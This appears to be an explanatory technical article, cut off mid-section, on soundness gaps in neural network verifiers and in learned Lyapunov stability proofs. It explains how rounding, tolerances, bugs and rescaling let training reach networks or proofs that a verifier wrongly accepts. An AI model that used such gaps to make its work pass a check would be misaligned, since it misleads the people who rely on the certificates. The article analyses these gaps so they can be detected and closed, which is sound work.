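# Training neural networks against a formal verifier that has soundness gaps

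## What a neural network verifier proves, and how it can be wrong

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated region. Testing cannot establish this, because a test covers one input at a time and even a small region contains more inputs than anyone could run. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out that some untried combination of speeds and angles produces the wrong advice. A verifier is meant to settle whether such a combination exists.

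Engineers also use verifiers during training. They can include the verifier's output in the quantity that training optimises (certified training), or retrain the network on the violations that the verifier finds. Training then pushes every weight in the network toward acceptance, so if the verifier has a mistake, training can end at a network that lacks the property but is accepted anyway, rather than at one that has it. How likely this is depends on what the verifier computes, which a single property is enough to show.

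### Robustness, margins and bounds

A neural network classifier gives each possible class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. A classifier that assigns an image x to class t is robust at x with radius ε if it also assigns every input within distance ε of x to class t. For images, "distance" usually means the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel may change independently by up to 0.1, as long as it stays within that range.

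Now take any input x′ in that region and subtract the best competing score from the score of class t. The result is positive when the network still predicts t. The true margin, m, is the worst value of this difference anywhere in the region:

m = min over x′ of [ score of t at x′ − highest other score at x′ ]

The network is robust at x exactly when m is above zero. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) sets up the problem this way. Other properties have the same form. For example, one of the ACAS Xu properties requires the advice "strong right" whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left, which means some difference between scores has to keep its sign over a whole region.

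Finding m exactly is hard. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes time exponential in the network's size in the worst case. A verifier therefore computes a number C, intended as a lower bound on m, and accepts when C is positive. A certificate is the verifier's claim that the property holds, or the mathematical object that backs the claim.

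The verifier's error is s = C − m. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false property. This is guaranteed if s is at or below zero for every network, because m must then be positive whenever C is. An unsound verifier can give an engineer a wrong answer. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it accepts every true property. An incomplete verifier may leave the engineer without an answer.

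A positive s does not by itself produce a false acceptance. That requires C above zero while m is zero or below, and since C = m + s, the condition is

−s < m ≤ 0.

If s is one millionth, the verifier is wrong only when the true margin falls in a strip one millionth wide, just below zero. A network that wasn't fitted to the verifier would rarely land there by chance, but there are other ways to get there. Someone can hold the network fixed and search for an input whose surrounding region has a margin in the strip. Someone who controls the weights can build a network with a large s, which widens the strip. Ordinary training can also lead there with no intent to deceive, because m and s both depend on the weights and change together. A successful attack by someone who chose every weight proves that the gap exists, but doesn't show how often training would produce a network that the verifier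 wrongly certifies.

### Complete methods and relaxations

Most networks in this literature use the ReLU function, relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. If we knew the state of every unit, the network would be a linear function and finding its worst input would be routine, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

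Complete methods tackle this combinatorial problem directly. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, is a satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values meets a set of constraints. Here the constraints describe an input in the region that violates the property, so any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. Reluplex postpones the case split by temporarily allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input and then repairing the inconsistency. It splits the unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Even so, checking one property on networks of only 300 ReLU units took about 110 hours of computation in total for the 41 networks on which the tool finished, and it timed out on four more.

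Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the same problem into an optimisation over ordinary numbers and yes-or-no variables. Suppose a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y then obeys

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), y ≤ u·a, with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0, which are the two cases of a ReLU. A general-purpose solver can then minimise the margin under these constraints. Tjeng and colleagues used their tool, MIPVerify, to settle every test image for one handwritten-digit classifier at ε = 0.1. They found an adversarial example (an altered image that changes the predicted class) for 4.38% of the images and certified the rest.

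A relaxation gives up this exactness for speed by replacing the network's behaviour with a simpler set that encloses it. For example, if a can take any value between 0 and 1 in the constraints above, with l = −1 and u = 1, then the constraints allow any output from 0 to 0.5 when z is 0, whereas a real ReLU outputs 0. Because the verifier now minimises over a larger set that contains the original one, C is at most m. The method is sound provided the larger set contains all of the network's behaviour, and its looseness is the difference m − C.

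The cheapest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. A tiny network shows what this loses. Let x range over [−1, 1], let two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both equal relu(x + 1), and let the output be

w·h₁ − w·h₂ + 0.5, with w positive.

The property is that the output stays positive. The two hidden units are always equal, so their contributions cancel and the output is 0.5 for every x, which makes the true margin 0.5. Interval arithmetic keeps the range [0, 2] for each of h₁ and h₂, but not the fact that they are equal. Its lower bound combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, a pair that no input produces, and is therefore 0.5 − 2w. With w = 1, the verifier computes C = −1.5 and cannot certify the network, even though the property holds. The error s is −2, so the bound is loose but sound.

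A complete method easily proves the property here. On this range x + 1 is never negative, so both units are always on, and the optimiser can use the fact that the terms cancel. If w shrinks below 0.25, the interval bound turns positive and the verifier accepts, although the network still computes the same function. Training that rewards a higher C can therefore succeed by moving the weights to where the bound is tight. This is harmless here because the property was already true.

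Many current tools combine the two approaches through branch and bound. The verifier computes a quick bound, and where the bound is not positive, it splits the region, or the state of one unit, into cases and tries again. In the example with w = 1, interval arithmetic on a piece of width d gives 0.5 − d. Three rounds of halving cut [−1, 1] into eight pieces of width 0.25, each with a bound of 0.25, which completes the proof. The search is sound only if the method that computes the quick bounds is sound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools in this annual contest were converging on branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

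### Rounding and tolerances

Everything so far assumed arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which consist of a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. After each operation, the machine rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. The largest relative error from one rounding is called the unit roundoff. In double precision, with 53 significant binary digits, it is 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶ (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021, *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*). In single precision, with 24 digits, it is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

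A single rounding error is small relative to the number being rounded, but it can be large relative to the final answer. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, while adding the same terms in a different order, as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, gives 1.

The small network above can also have this problem. If w = 2²⁴ and x = 0, both hidden units equal 1. If the computer subtracts one large term from the other before adding 0.5, the output is 0.5. If it adds 0.5 to the first large term and then subtracts the second, the output is 0, and the property fails. A complete verifier that used exact real arithmetic would accept this network with a margin of 0.5, while interval arithmetic, though cruder, would reject it.

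Real networks add up thousands of terms in each layer, in an order that depends on the software library and the hardware. Jia and Rinard ran one network with five PyTorch implementations of the same layer type and found that the outputs already differed after the first layer. The function a network computes therefore depends slightly on the implementation. Zombori and colleagues observe that verification research almost always studies the idealised network in exact arithmetic. They argue that it is more appropriate to study the network as it runs, allowing for any order of operations the machine may use. The margin m can differ between the two, so a verifier may be sound for the idealised network's margin and unsound for the margin of the network as it runs.

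Verifiers also make rounding errors. Exact arithmetic would avoid them, but Katz and colleagues estimate that it is at least an order of magnitude slower, and a large network can require millions of steps. They used double precision, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and rebuilt their table of equations when the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They say this raises confidence but "does not guarantee soundness". A verifier can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds stay valid despite rounding. According to Jia and Rinard, some incomplete verifiers did this by 2020, but most did not.

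Because of rounding, numerical programs seldom check that a condition holds exactly. They ignore violations smaller than some tolerance τ, so they can pass a property whose true margin is almost as low as −τ. Whether that is harmless depends on the scale of the numbers. Multiplying all the weights and biases in a classifier's last layer by 10⁻⁶ leaves every prediction the same but shrinks every margin a millionfold, so a tolerance that used to be negligible may now exceed all of them.

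This choice can change the competition results considerably. In 2025 the organisers scored the tools twice, once requiring a counterexample to violate the property exactly when they re-ran it, and once allowing it to miss by up to 10⁻⁶. Kaulen and colleagues added the lenient rule because the same counterexample sometimes gave different outputs on different hardware. Under that rule, the number of main-track results listed as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample rose from 62 to 495. The number counted as proofs fell by the same 433, of which 382 belonged to one tool, SobolBox. These 433 results are not necessarily all false proofs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tolerance on the constraints changes the problem, so one tool may correctly prove the original property while another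 presents a counterexample that is valid only for the loosened one. For 2026 the organisers required the input of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴ still earns full points, but it no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof.

### Where a false acceptance can enter

A positive C on a network that lacks the property can come from four places.

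- **The verifier's arithmetic.** Rounding inside the verifier can push C above the value that exact calculation would give.
- **Its tolerances.** The verifier can find a real violation and discard it as too small to count.
- **Its relaxation or its code.** The set that should enclose the network's behaviour can leave part of it out, through an error in the mathematics or an ordinary bug.
- **The deployed network.** The proof can be correct for the model that the verifier analysed, while the network in use has a different number format, different hardware or a different order of operations.

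Verifiers have bugs in practice. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code with known answers, and 3% of all verdicts were wrong. Several tools raised false alarms, but one, PeSCo, returned incorrect "safe" verdicts at a rate of around 17%. Outside such tests, the correct answer is usually unknown. When tools disagree, the competition requires the tool claiming a violation to produce a valid counterexample, so a false proof is not penalized unless someone finds an input that refutes it.

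## How verifiers entered the training loop, 2017 to 2019

The first neural network verifiers could often prove little about the networks they checked, which had been trained only for accuracy. Complete verifiers were too slow, and the bounds from relaxations usually fell far below the true margin.

Adversarial training can produce a network that resists attacks but that a verifier can rarely certify. Each training step searches for a small perturbation of an image that increases the network's loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the perturbed image. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 88.23% of the test images correctly, and 73.26% were still correct after a strong set of attacks with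 ε = 2/255. A modern complete verifier, given up to 600 seconds per image, could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 images.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an image of a handwritten eight. An attack with 200 steps and ten restarts found no perturbation that changed the network's prediction, but an exhaustive search of the same set of perturbations found one that made the network read the image as a two.

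In 2017, researchers began to train networks so that a verifier could certify them. Tjeng and colleagues describe how this differs from adversarial training. Both methods try to minimise the worst loss (the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer) over a region of inputs, but calculating that loss exactly takes too much computation. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point the attack found, which may be lower than the true worst loss. Certified training minimises a loss built from the verifier's bound, which cannot be lower than the true worst loss if the verifier is sound.

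### Three ways to train against a verifier

**A gradient through the bound.** Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, wanted a bound cheap enough to compute at every training step, and considered exact solvers too costly for this. For a ReLU unit whose input z lies between a negative l and a positive u, they used the relaxation from the previous section, which amounts to

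y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. Finding the lowest margin under these constraints is a linear program, because the margin and the constraints are both linear. Solving one for every training image and every wrong class would still take too long, but Wong and Kolter need only a lower bound on the answer. Each linear program has a dual, a second problem in which every admissible candidate gives such a bound. They pick one candidate by a fixed formula and accept a slightly looser bound.

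Computing that bound takes one backward pass through a modified copy of the network. The pass multiplies by each layer's transposed weights. At each ReLU unit, it keeps the value if the unit is always on, replaces it with zero if the unit is always off, and otherwise scales it by u/(u − l). The undecided units also add an adjustment to the total. The same procedure supplies l and u, one layer at a time. Because the bound is computed from the weights by ordinary arithmetic, standard software can calculate how a small change in each weight would change it. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, training with this bound produced a network with a provable error rate below 5.8% for any perturbation up to ε = 0.1.

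Gowal and colleagues used interval arithmetic instead, under the name interval bound propagation (IBP). It describes the possible values at each layer by a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. At the last layer, the method assembles the worst combination of scores, with the correct class at its lowest possible value and every other class at its highest. The training loss is

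κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores).

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to the full radius. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a later version of Wong and Kolter's method.

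The small network from the previous section has the interval bound C = 0.5 − 2w. The gradient of C with respect to w is −2, so training to raise C lowers w. Going from w = 1 to w = 0.2 raises C from −1.5 to 0.1 without changing the function that the network computes. Wong and Kolter's relaxation gives 0.5 for every w here, because both units are always on, so training against it would not change w. The gradient of a bound therefore contains information about the particular verifier, including how its error changes with each weight.

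In counterexample-guided training, an engineer trains the network, runs a complete verifier, adds any violating inputs it finds to the training data, and retrains, repeating until the verifier finds none. Work on learned stability proofs for controllers relies on this loop. Each violating input gives information about the network, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. In the example with w = 1, a complete verifier finds no violation, so the loop stops immediately, leaving w unchanged.

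The counterexamples contain no direct information about the verifier's error, but the stopping rule depends on that error. If the verifier overlooks some kind of violation, no counterexample of that kind enters the training data. Training repairs the violations that the verifier can find, and the loop may end with a network that has only those it misses. The loop pushes the weights neither toward such a network, as a gradient through the verifier could, nor away from it.

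With a **pass-or-fail reward**, the training algorithm learns only whether the verifier accepted. In the example, the interval verifier rejects w = 1 and w = 0.5 and accepts w = 0.2, without indicating how close the rejected values were. The algorithm has to generate many candidates and make the accepted ones more likely, as in reinforcement learning against proof checkers. Each answer reveals very little about the verifier, but the reward is the same for a true property and for a false one that the verifier accepts. Once the algorithm finds a false acceptance, it will therefore produce more of them.

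### What can change when the bound rises

C is the sum of the true margin m and the verifier's error s, so a change in C during training can come from either or both. A training algorithm that uses only C cannot separate the two changes.

Suppose first that s is never positive. Then −s is the looseness of the bound, and C can rise only if the margin rises or the looseness shrinks. If the looseness shrinks enough, C can rise even as the margin falls. For example, if the margin drops from 0.5 to 0.2 while the looseness drops from 2 to 0.1, C rises from −1.5 to 0.1. This can make a network worse than it needs to be, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

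A bug in the verifier can make s positive for some weights. Suppose the constant in the small network is an adjustable number b, so that the output is w·h₁ − w·h₂ + b. The two hidden terms cancel, so the output and the true margin both equal b for every input. A correct interval verifier computes C = b − 2w. If a bug swaps the two ends of each interval, the verifier computes C = b + 2w instead, and its error is s = 2w, which is positive.

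If training starts at b = −0.5 and w = 0.05 and follows the gradient of C, w rises twice as fast as b, because the gradient is 2 for w and 1 for b. When b reaches −0.4, w is 0.25 and C is 0.1, so the verifier accepts a network whose output is −0.4 everywhere. Nobody intended this, and the same training procedure works well with a correct verifier. With the correct formula, training would lower w to zero, and C could then become positive only if b rose above zero, which would make the property true.

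Real cases are less extreme. Running the network would reveal an error this crude. Certified training also normally includes a loss on the unperturbed training images, which discourages a negative margin at the image itself, so a false acceptance is more likely to involve a violation elsewhere in the region. Even if s is positive for some weights, training may not reach them. Whether it does depends on where training starts, how s changes along the way, and whether raising m is easier.

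### How networks adapt to a loose bound

Experiments with sound bounds show how strongly training can fit a network to its verifier. Interval arithmetic certifies ordinary networks poorly, but Gowal and colleagues found that it works well on networks trained against it. They checked their networks again with an exact solver, using a relaxation when the solver ran out of time. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval arithmetic alone guaranteed an error rate of at most 8.21%, and the second check lowered this bound only to 8.05%. The best earlier result they cite was 19.32%. On CIFAR-10, the second check lowered the bound from 68.44% to 67.96% at ε = 8/255, and from 55.88% to 49.98% at ε = 2/255. They also found that the bounds for a toy network began very loose and tightened during training.

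Gowal and colleagues note that, in several earlier studies, networks trained against one verification procedure were easy to certify only with that procedure, so they used the solver for their comparisons. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Lipschitz Thinking*. They say that a better bound on how fast a network's output can change does not by itself give large certificates, because ordinary training never pushed the network toward having them.

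Training against interval bounds reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the interval-trained network misclassified 50.51% of unperturbed test images, compared with 16.66% for ordinary training and 20.33% for adversarial training. On a reduced version of ImageNet with a thousand classes and ε = 1/255, the error rate rose from 48.84% to 84.04%. One likely reason is that interval bounds ignore cancellations between large weights, as in the small network. Networks can use these cancellations to make fine distinctions, but interval training penalises them.

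### The paradox of certified training

A tighter relaxation should partly avoid this drawback, since it leaves less looseness for training to remove. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* by training the same MNIST network with five relaxations at ε = 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness by how many images it could certify as the radius grew, using a separate, ordinarily trained network. A higher number means a tighter relaxation.

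| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Test images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (equivalent to Wong and Kolter's) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation did best overall. Across four image datasets, no tighter relaxation consistently beat it, although one did slightly better on one network.

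Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best weights for the tighter one certify at least as many images. The difficulty with tighter relaxations must therefore lie in finding those weights, and they propose two causes.

One is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Their example is similar to the small network above. Let x range over [−1, 1], let two hidden units both equal relu(x + v), and let the output be their difference, which is always zero. The relaxation hBox uses intervals for a unit that may be on or off, but keeps the exact formula for a unit that is always on. For v between −1 and 1, each unit ranges from 0 to 1 + v, so the lower bound on the output is −(1 + v). At v = 0.9 this is −1.9. Once v reaches 1, both units are always on, the terms cancel and the bound jumps to 0. But the gradient at 0.9 doesn't reflect this jump.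 Following it to raise the bound lowers v to −1, where the bound is also 0, but only because both units are off for every input and contribute nothing to the network.

The second cause is sensitivity. With interval bounds, the output bound is piecewise linear as the first layer's weights move along a line. With DeepZ and CROWN, it is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and gradient descent can get stuck when optimizing it. Every relaxation that trained poorly had at least one of these two defects. This supports the explanation but does not fully establish it, because Jovanović and colleagues could not say how much each defect contributes, and none of their attempts to fix a defect produced a relaxation that beat IBP.

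The result also matters for unsound verifiers. Even if a soundness gap gives some weights a very high C, training may not reach those weights, because no gradient leads to them.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The leading methods for ReLU networks no longer train on the interval bound alone. One of them, MTL-IBP, mixes the two kinds of loss, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out:

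(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from interval bounds).

A small α gives something close to adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure interval training. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds over a smaller box around a point that an attack has found. The box covers only part of the region, so the result is not a valid bound for the whole region. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe the SABR loss as unsound in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. This doesn't affect the validity of the certificates, because a separate complete verifier checks the network after training and nobody treats the training loss as a proof.

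De Palma improved on these methods by training a network both to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one and to minimize a mixed loss. His CIFAR-10 results are the state of the art for ReLU networks. The table compares them with those of Gowal and colleagues, whose 2018 accuracies are calculated as 100% minus the error rates they report.

| | Correct on unperturbed images | Certified |
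|---|---|---|
| ε = 2/255, Gowal and colleagues | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| ε = 2/255, De Palma | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| ε = 8/255, Gowal and colleagues | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| ε = 8/255, De Palma | 55.2% | 35.1% |

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at the larger radius, 8/255, has stalled. They retuned four methods over the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and certified robustness, and even plain IBP still gave some of the best available combinations at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius. SortNet, an architecture with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change, does better there.

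Some of the reported progress was also an artefact of tuning, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by performance on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on separate validation images instead, the trade-offs between accuracy and certification were always worse. Their search tried 300 settings per benchmark and kept those that scored well on accuracy and on certification by fast incomplete verifiers. So even where no gradient passes through the final verifier, people still select networks by what verifiers accept. This selection influences networks much less than training every weight against a bound does, but it would favour a setting that happened to benefit from a verifier's mistake.

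### Three kinds of evidence about a soundness gap

The three routes to a false acceptance named in the previous section give three kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions about training.

A successful search over inputs to a fixed network shows that the soundness gap affects a real network. It gives little evidence of whether training would move a network toward the gap, because the weights don't change in response to the verifier.

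An adversary can build weights that show how large s can get. This matters to anyone who receives a network from a party they don't trust, but training might never produce such weights.

Evidence from **ordinary training** is a network that someone trained against a verifier without trying to exploit its flaws, and that the verifier accepts even though the property is false. This kind of evidence bears most directly on whether optimisation finds soundness gaps. It is also the hardest to obtain, because something other than the verifier has to establish that the property is false. Researchers would have to check many accepted networks to estimate how often this happens, and compare the rate with that of networks trained without the verifier to show that the training caused it.

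The certified training experiments provide a limited check of the verifier's soundness. If attacks succeeded on a larger share of images than the verifier's guaranteed maximum error rate, at least one certificate would be false. For Gowal and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.3, attacks succeeded on 6.12% of images and the guaranteed maximum was 8.05%, which is consistent with a sound verifier. A small soundness gap could still go undetected, because an attack can easily miss a violation confined to a tiny part of the input region. If the true margin is only a ten-millionth below zero, whether the attack registers a violation may also depend on rounding.

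## Loose tolerances in learned stability proofs, 2019 to 2026

In a proof that a machine is stable, the margin shrinks to zero at one known point of the region, however good the controller is. The true margin of an image classifier, by contrast, is seldom within a millionth of zero unless something pushes it there. Numerical checks are difficult near the point where a stability proof's margin reaches zero, and engineers often loosen the checks to get past it.

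A controller is a rule that reads the state of a machine and decides what its motors do. The state x is a list of numbers, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. With a given controller in place, the current state determines how the state changes:

x′ = f(x),

where the prime mark, in this section, means the rate of change over time. Engineers choose the coordinates so that x = 0 is the equilibrium, the resting state to which the machine should return. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. A region of attraction is a set of starting states from which trajectories never leave the set and always converge to the equilibrium.

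The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region,
- V′(x) < 0 for every other x in the region.

Here V′ is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory, which equals the dot product of the gradient of V and f(x). V behaves like the energy of a system with friction, falling everywhere except at the equilibrium. If the set of states with V ≤ β lies inside the region, no trajectory can leave that set, because V would have to rise, so the set is a region of attraction. For the system x′ = −x, the function V = x² works, since V′ = −2x².

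The true margin at a state is the smaller of V and −V′, both of which are zero at the equilibrium. The conditions exempt that point, but the margin gets arbitrarily close to zero at states near it.

### Training a controller together with its proof

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, which they presented at a conference in 2019, trained a controller and a Lyapunov function at the same time. V is a small neural network with smooth tanh units, because the proof needs its derivatives. The controller is almost always linear in practice. Both start with a loss called the Lyapunov risk, which is the average over sampled states of

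max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V′(x)), plus V(0)².

Chang and colleagues train on counterexamples found by a solver called dReal, which serves as the verifier. They tested the method on a pendulum, a vehicle following a path, a model of a hovering aircraft and a two-link robot. They report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear design method.

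The Lyapunov risk is zero for every true Lyapunov function. It is also zero for the function V = 0, whatever the controller does, and a small calculation shows that ordinary training can head there. Let the machine obey x′ = x + u, let the controller be u = −k·x, and let V = c·x². Then

V′ = 2c(1 − k)x²,

and the machine is stable only if k is above 1. For states sampled evenly from [−1, 1], x² averages 1/3, so as long as c is positive and k is below 1 the risk is (2/3)·c·(1 − k). Training can lower it by raising k, which makes the machine more stable, or by lowering c, which merely flattens V. Gradient descent does both at once. It raises k at a rate proportional to c and lowers c at a rate proportional to 1 − k, and with very small steps the quantity c² − (1 − k)² stays constant.

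The outcome therefore depends on the starting point. From c = 1 and k = 0.5, k reaches 1 while c is still 0.87, and a little more training makes the machine stable. From c = 0.5 and k = 0, c reaches zero when k is only 0.13, so the risk is zero but the machine is still unstable. A verifier that applied the conditions exactly would reject this V, and Chang and colleagues also start from the LQR controller, which already stabilises the machine near the equilibrium. But the calculation shows that the loss alone does not keep training away from a flat V, so the method relies heavily on the verifier to reject one.

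### What dReal's delta means

dReal is a satisfiability solver like Reluplex, but for formulas that contain functions such as sine and tanh. Chang and colleagues give it a formula that describes a violation, namely a state in the region with V ≤ 0 or V′ ≥ 0. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe how such a solver proceeds. It applies interval arithmetic to V and V′ on boxes of states, and keeps splitting the boxes that this leaves undecided. If a box becomes narrower than a chosen precision and is still undecided, the solver reports it as a violation.

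This makes dReal delta-complete, which means that it always returns one of two answers, for a small number δ that the user chooses:

- "Unsatisfiable": the original formula has no solution.
- "Delta-satisfiable": a slightly weakened formula has a solution.

dReal weakens a formula by loosening each comparison by about δ, so that V′ ≥ 0 becomes V′ ≥ −δ. If it finds no violating state, the original conditions hold everywhere it searched, for any δ. A reported violation may be a false alarm. For example, with V = x² and x′ = −x, V′ is −2x². At δ = 0.01, the value Chang and colleagues used, the weakened formula has solutions wherever |x| is below about 0.07, so dReal may report a violation there although the system is stable.

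δ makes the verifier incomplete but not unsound. The false alarms also do little harm in training, because Chang and colleagues add the reported states to the training data without labels and compute the loss at each one from the actual values of V and V′. Flattening V doesn't help it pass, because false alarms become possible over a wider range. With V = 0.01x², that range grows from 0.07 to about 0.7.

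Near the equilibrium, the solver keeps returning false alarms. On a box from 0 to w, the interval for V′ = −2x² runs from −2w² to 0, so it contains zero however small w becomes. The solver therefore cannot confirm that V′ is negative there, and the loop never ends. To make it terminate, engineers have to change the condition the solver checks, which can break soundness.

### A flat V under an absolute tolerance

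One possible change is to ignore small violations. Take the system x′ = x, which has no working controller. Every state except 0 moves away from the equilibrium, and its distance doubles about every 0.7 time units. Choose V = c·x² on [−1, 1]. V is positive away from 0, but so is V′ = 2c·x², whose largest value is 2c.

With c = 4 × 10⁻⁷, the largest violation is 8 × 10⁻⁷. A verifier that allows violations up to 10⁻⁶ accepts V as proof of stability, although V rises along every trajectory. Allowing a violation of 10⁻⁶ is the same as adding 10⁻⁶ to the margin, so the verifier's error s is 10⁻⁶ and the margin of −8 × 10⁻⁷ falls inside the strip of false acceptances.

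This example doesn't depend on the system being simple. Multiplying V by a positive number, like rescaling a classifier's last layer, changes the margins but not whether the property holds. On a bounded region, multiplying a smooth V by a small enough positive number brings V′ below the tolerance everywhere, and the verifier then accepts any system. The unlucky start in the training example above drives c toward the range where this happens. With large steps, c jumps back and forth across zero, but with shrinking steps it can settle at a value the verifier accepts.

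Requiring V to be at least x² prevents the trick. In the example, c must then be at least 1, so the largest violation is at least 2. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2023) builds such a requirement into the network. Its V adds a sum of squared network outputs to a quadratic function that is at least γ‖x‖², where γ is a positive constant and ‖x‖ is the distance from the equilibrium. Because the squares cannot be negative, V is at least γ‖x‖² for any choice of weights.

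Even then, a tolerance τ lets some unstable systems through. The system x′ = 4 × 10⁻⁷·x with V = x² has a largest violation of 8 × 10⁻⁷, and a verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts it. The failure is slow, however. If time is in seconds, the state takes about 20 days to double. In general, if V is at least ‖x‖² and V′ is at most τ, then V can grow by at most τ per unit of time, and as long as the state remains in the region

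‖x(t)‖² ≤ V(x(0)) + τ·t.

So a tolerant check on a V of known scale proves something useful about short runs. But with c = 4 × 10⁻⁷, the same argument gives only a limit of 2.5 per time unit on the growth of x², which is useless in a region of width 2.

A stronger repair is a decrease margin. Instead of V′ < 0, the verifier checks V′ ≤ −κ‖x‖² for some positive κ. If it ignores violations up to τ, it has still proved that

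V′ ≤ τ − κ‖x‖²,

which is negative wherever ‖x‖ is above √(τ/κ). With τ = 10⁻⁶ and κ = 0.01, the proof holds at every distance above 0.01 from the equilibrium. The flat V no longer passes, because its violation at x = 1 is now more than κ.

Hu and colleagues add margins to the training loss for both conditions. The loss penalises V wherever it is below ε‖z‖² and V′ wherever it is above −ε‖z‖², so V = 0 no longer has zero loss. Here z is the state with each coordinate rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so that the margin means the same for an angle as for a speed. They note that ε is hard to choose because a large margin makes the controller react violently and can make training diverge, while a margin smaller than the solver's precision can stall the solver.

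Similar margins appear in work on safety, where the aim is to keep a system out of a forbidden set. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) train a controller together with a function B that must be at most zero on the starting states, above zero on the forbidden ones, and falling wherever it equals zero. Multiplying B by a tiny number would defeat an absolute tolerance here as well, so the fixed positive margins in their loss do more than make training easier. But none of their conditions involves a comparison to zero at an equilibrium, so this kind of proof has no point where the margin must vanish.

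Chang and colleagues loosened their conditions in two of their four examples. For the hovering aircraft and the robot, they "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" after training had converged, so that dReal would avoid numerical problems, and they refer readers to the project's website for the effect. dReal's answer is then exact for the relaxed conditions. Its implications for the original conditions depend on the size of the relaxation relative to the scale of V, for the reasons above. A relaxation doesn't make the certificates false, but a guarantee of stability needs an argument beyond the solver's answer.

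### Polynomial proofs from numerical solvers

The same trouble is older than neural networks. Before them, engineers often looked for a polynomial V and tried to write both V and −V′ as sums of squares, since a sum of squares cannot be negative. To show that a polynomial p is a sum of squares, a solver looks for a symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues such that

p(x) = zᵀQz,

where z is a list of powers of the state variables, such as 1 and x. This is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve, but only approximately.

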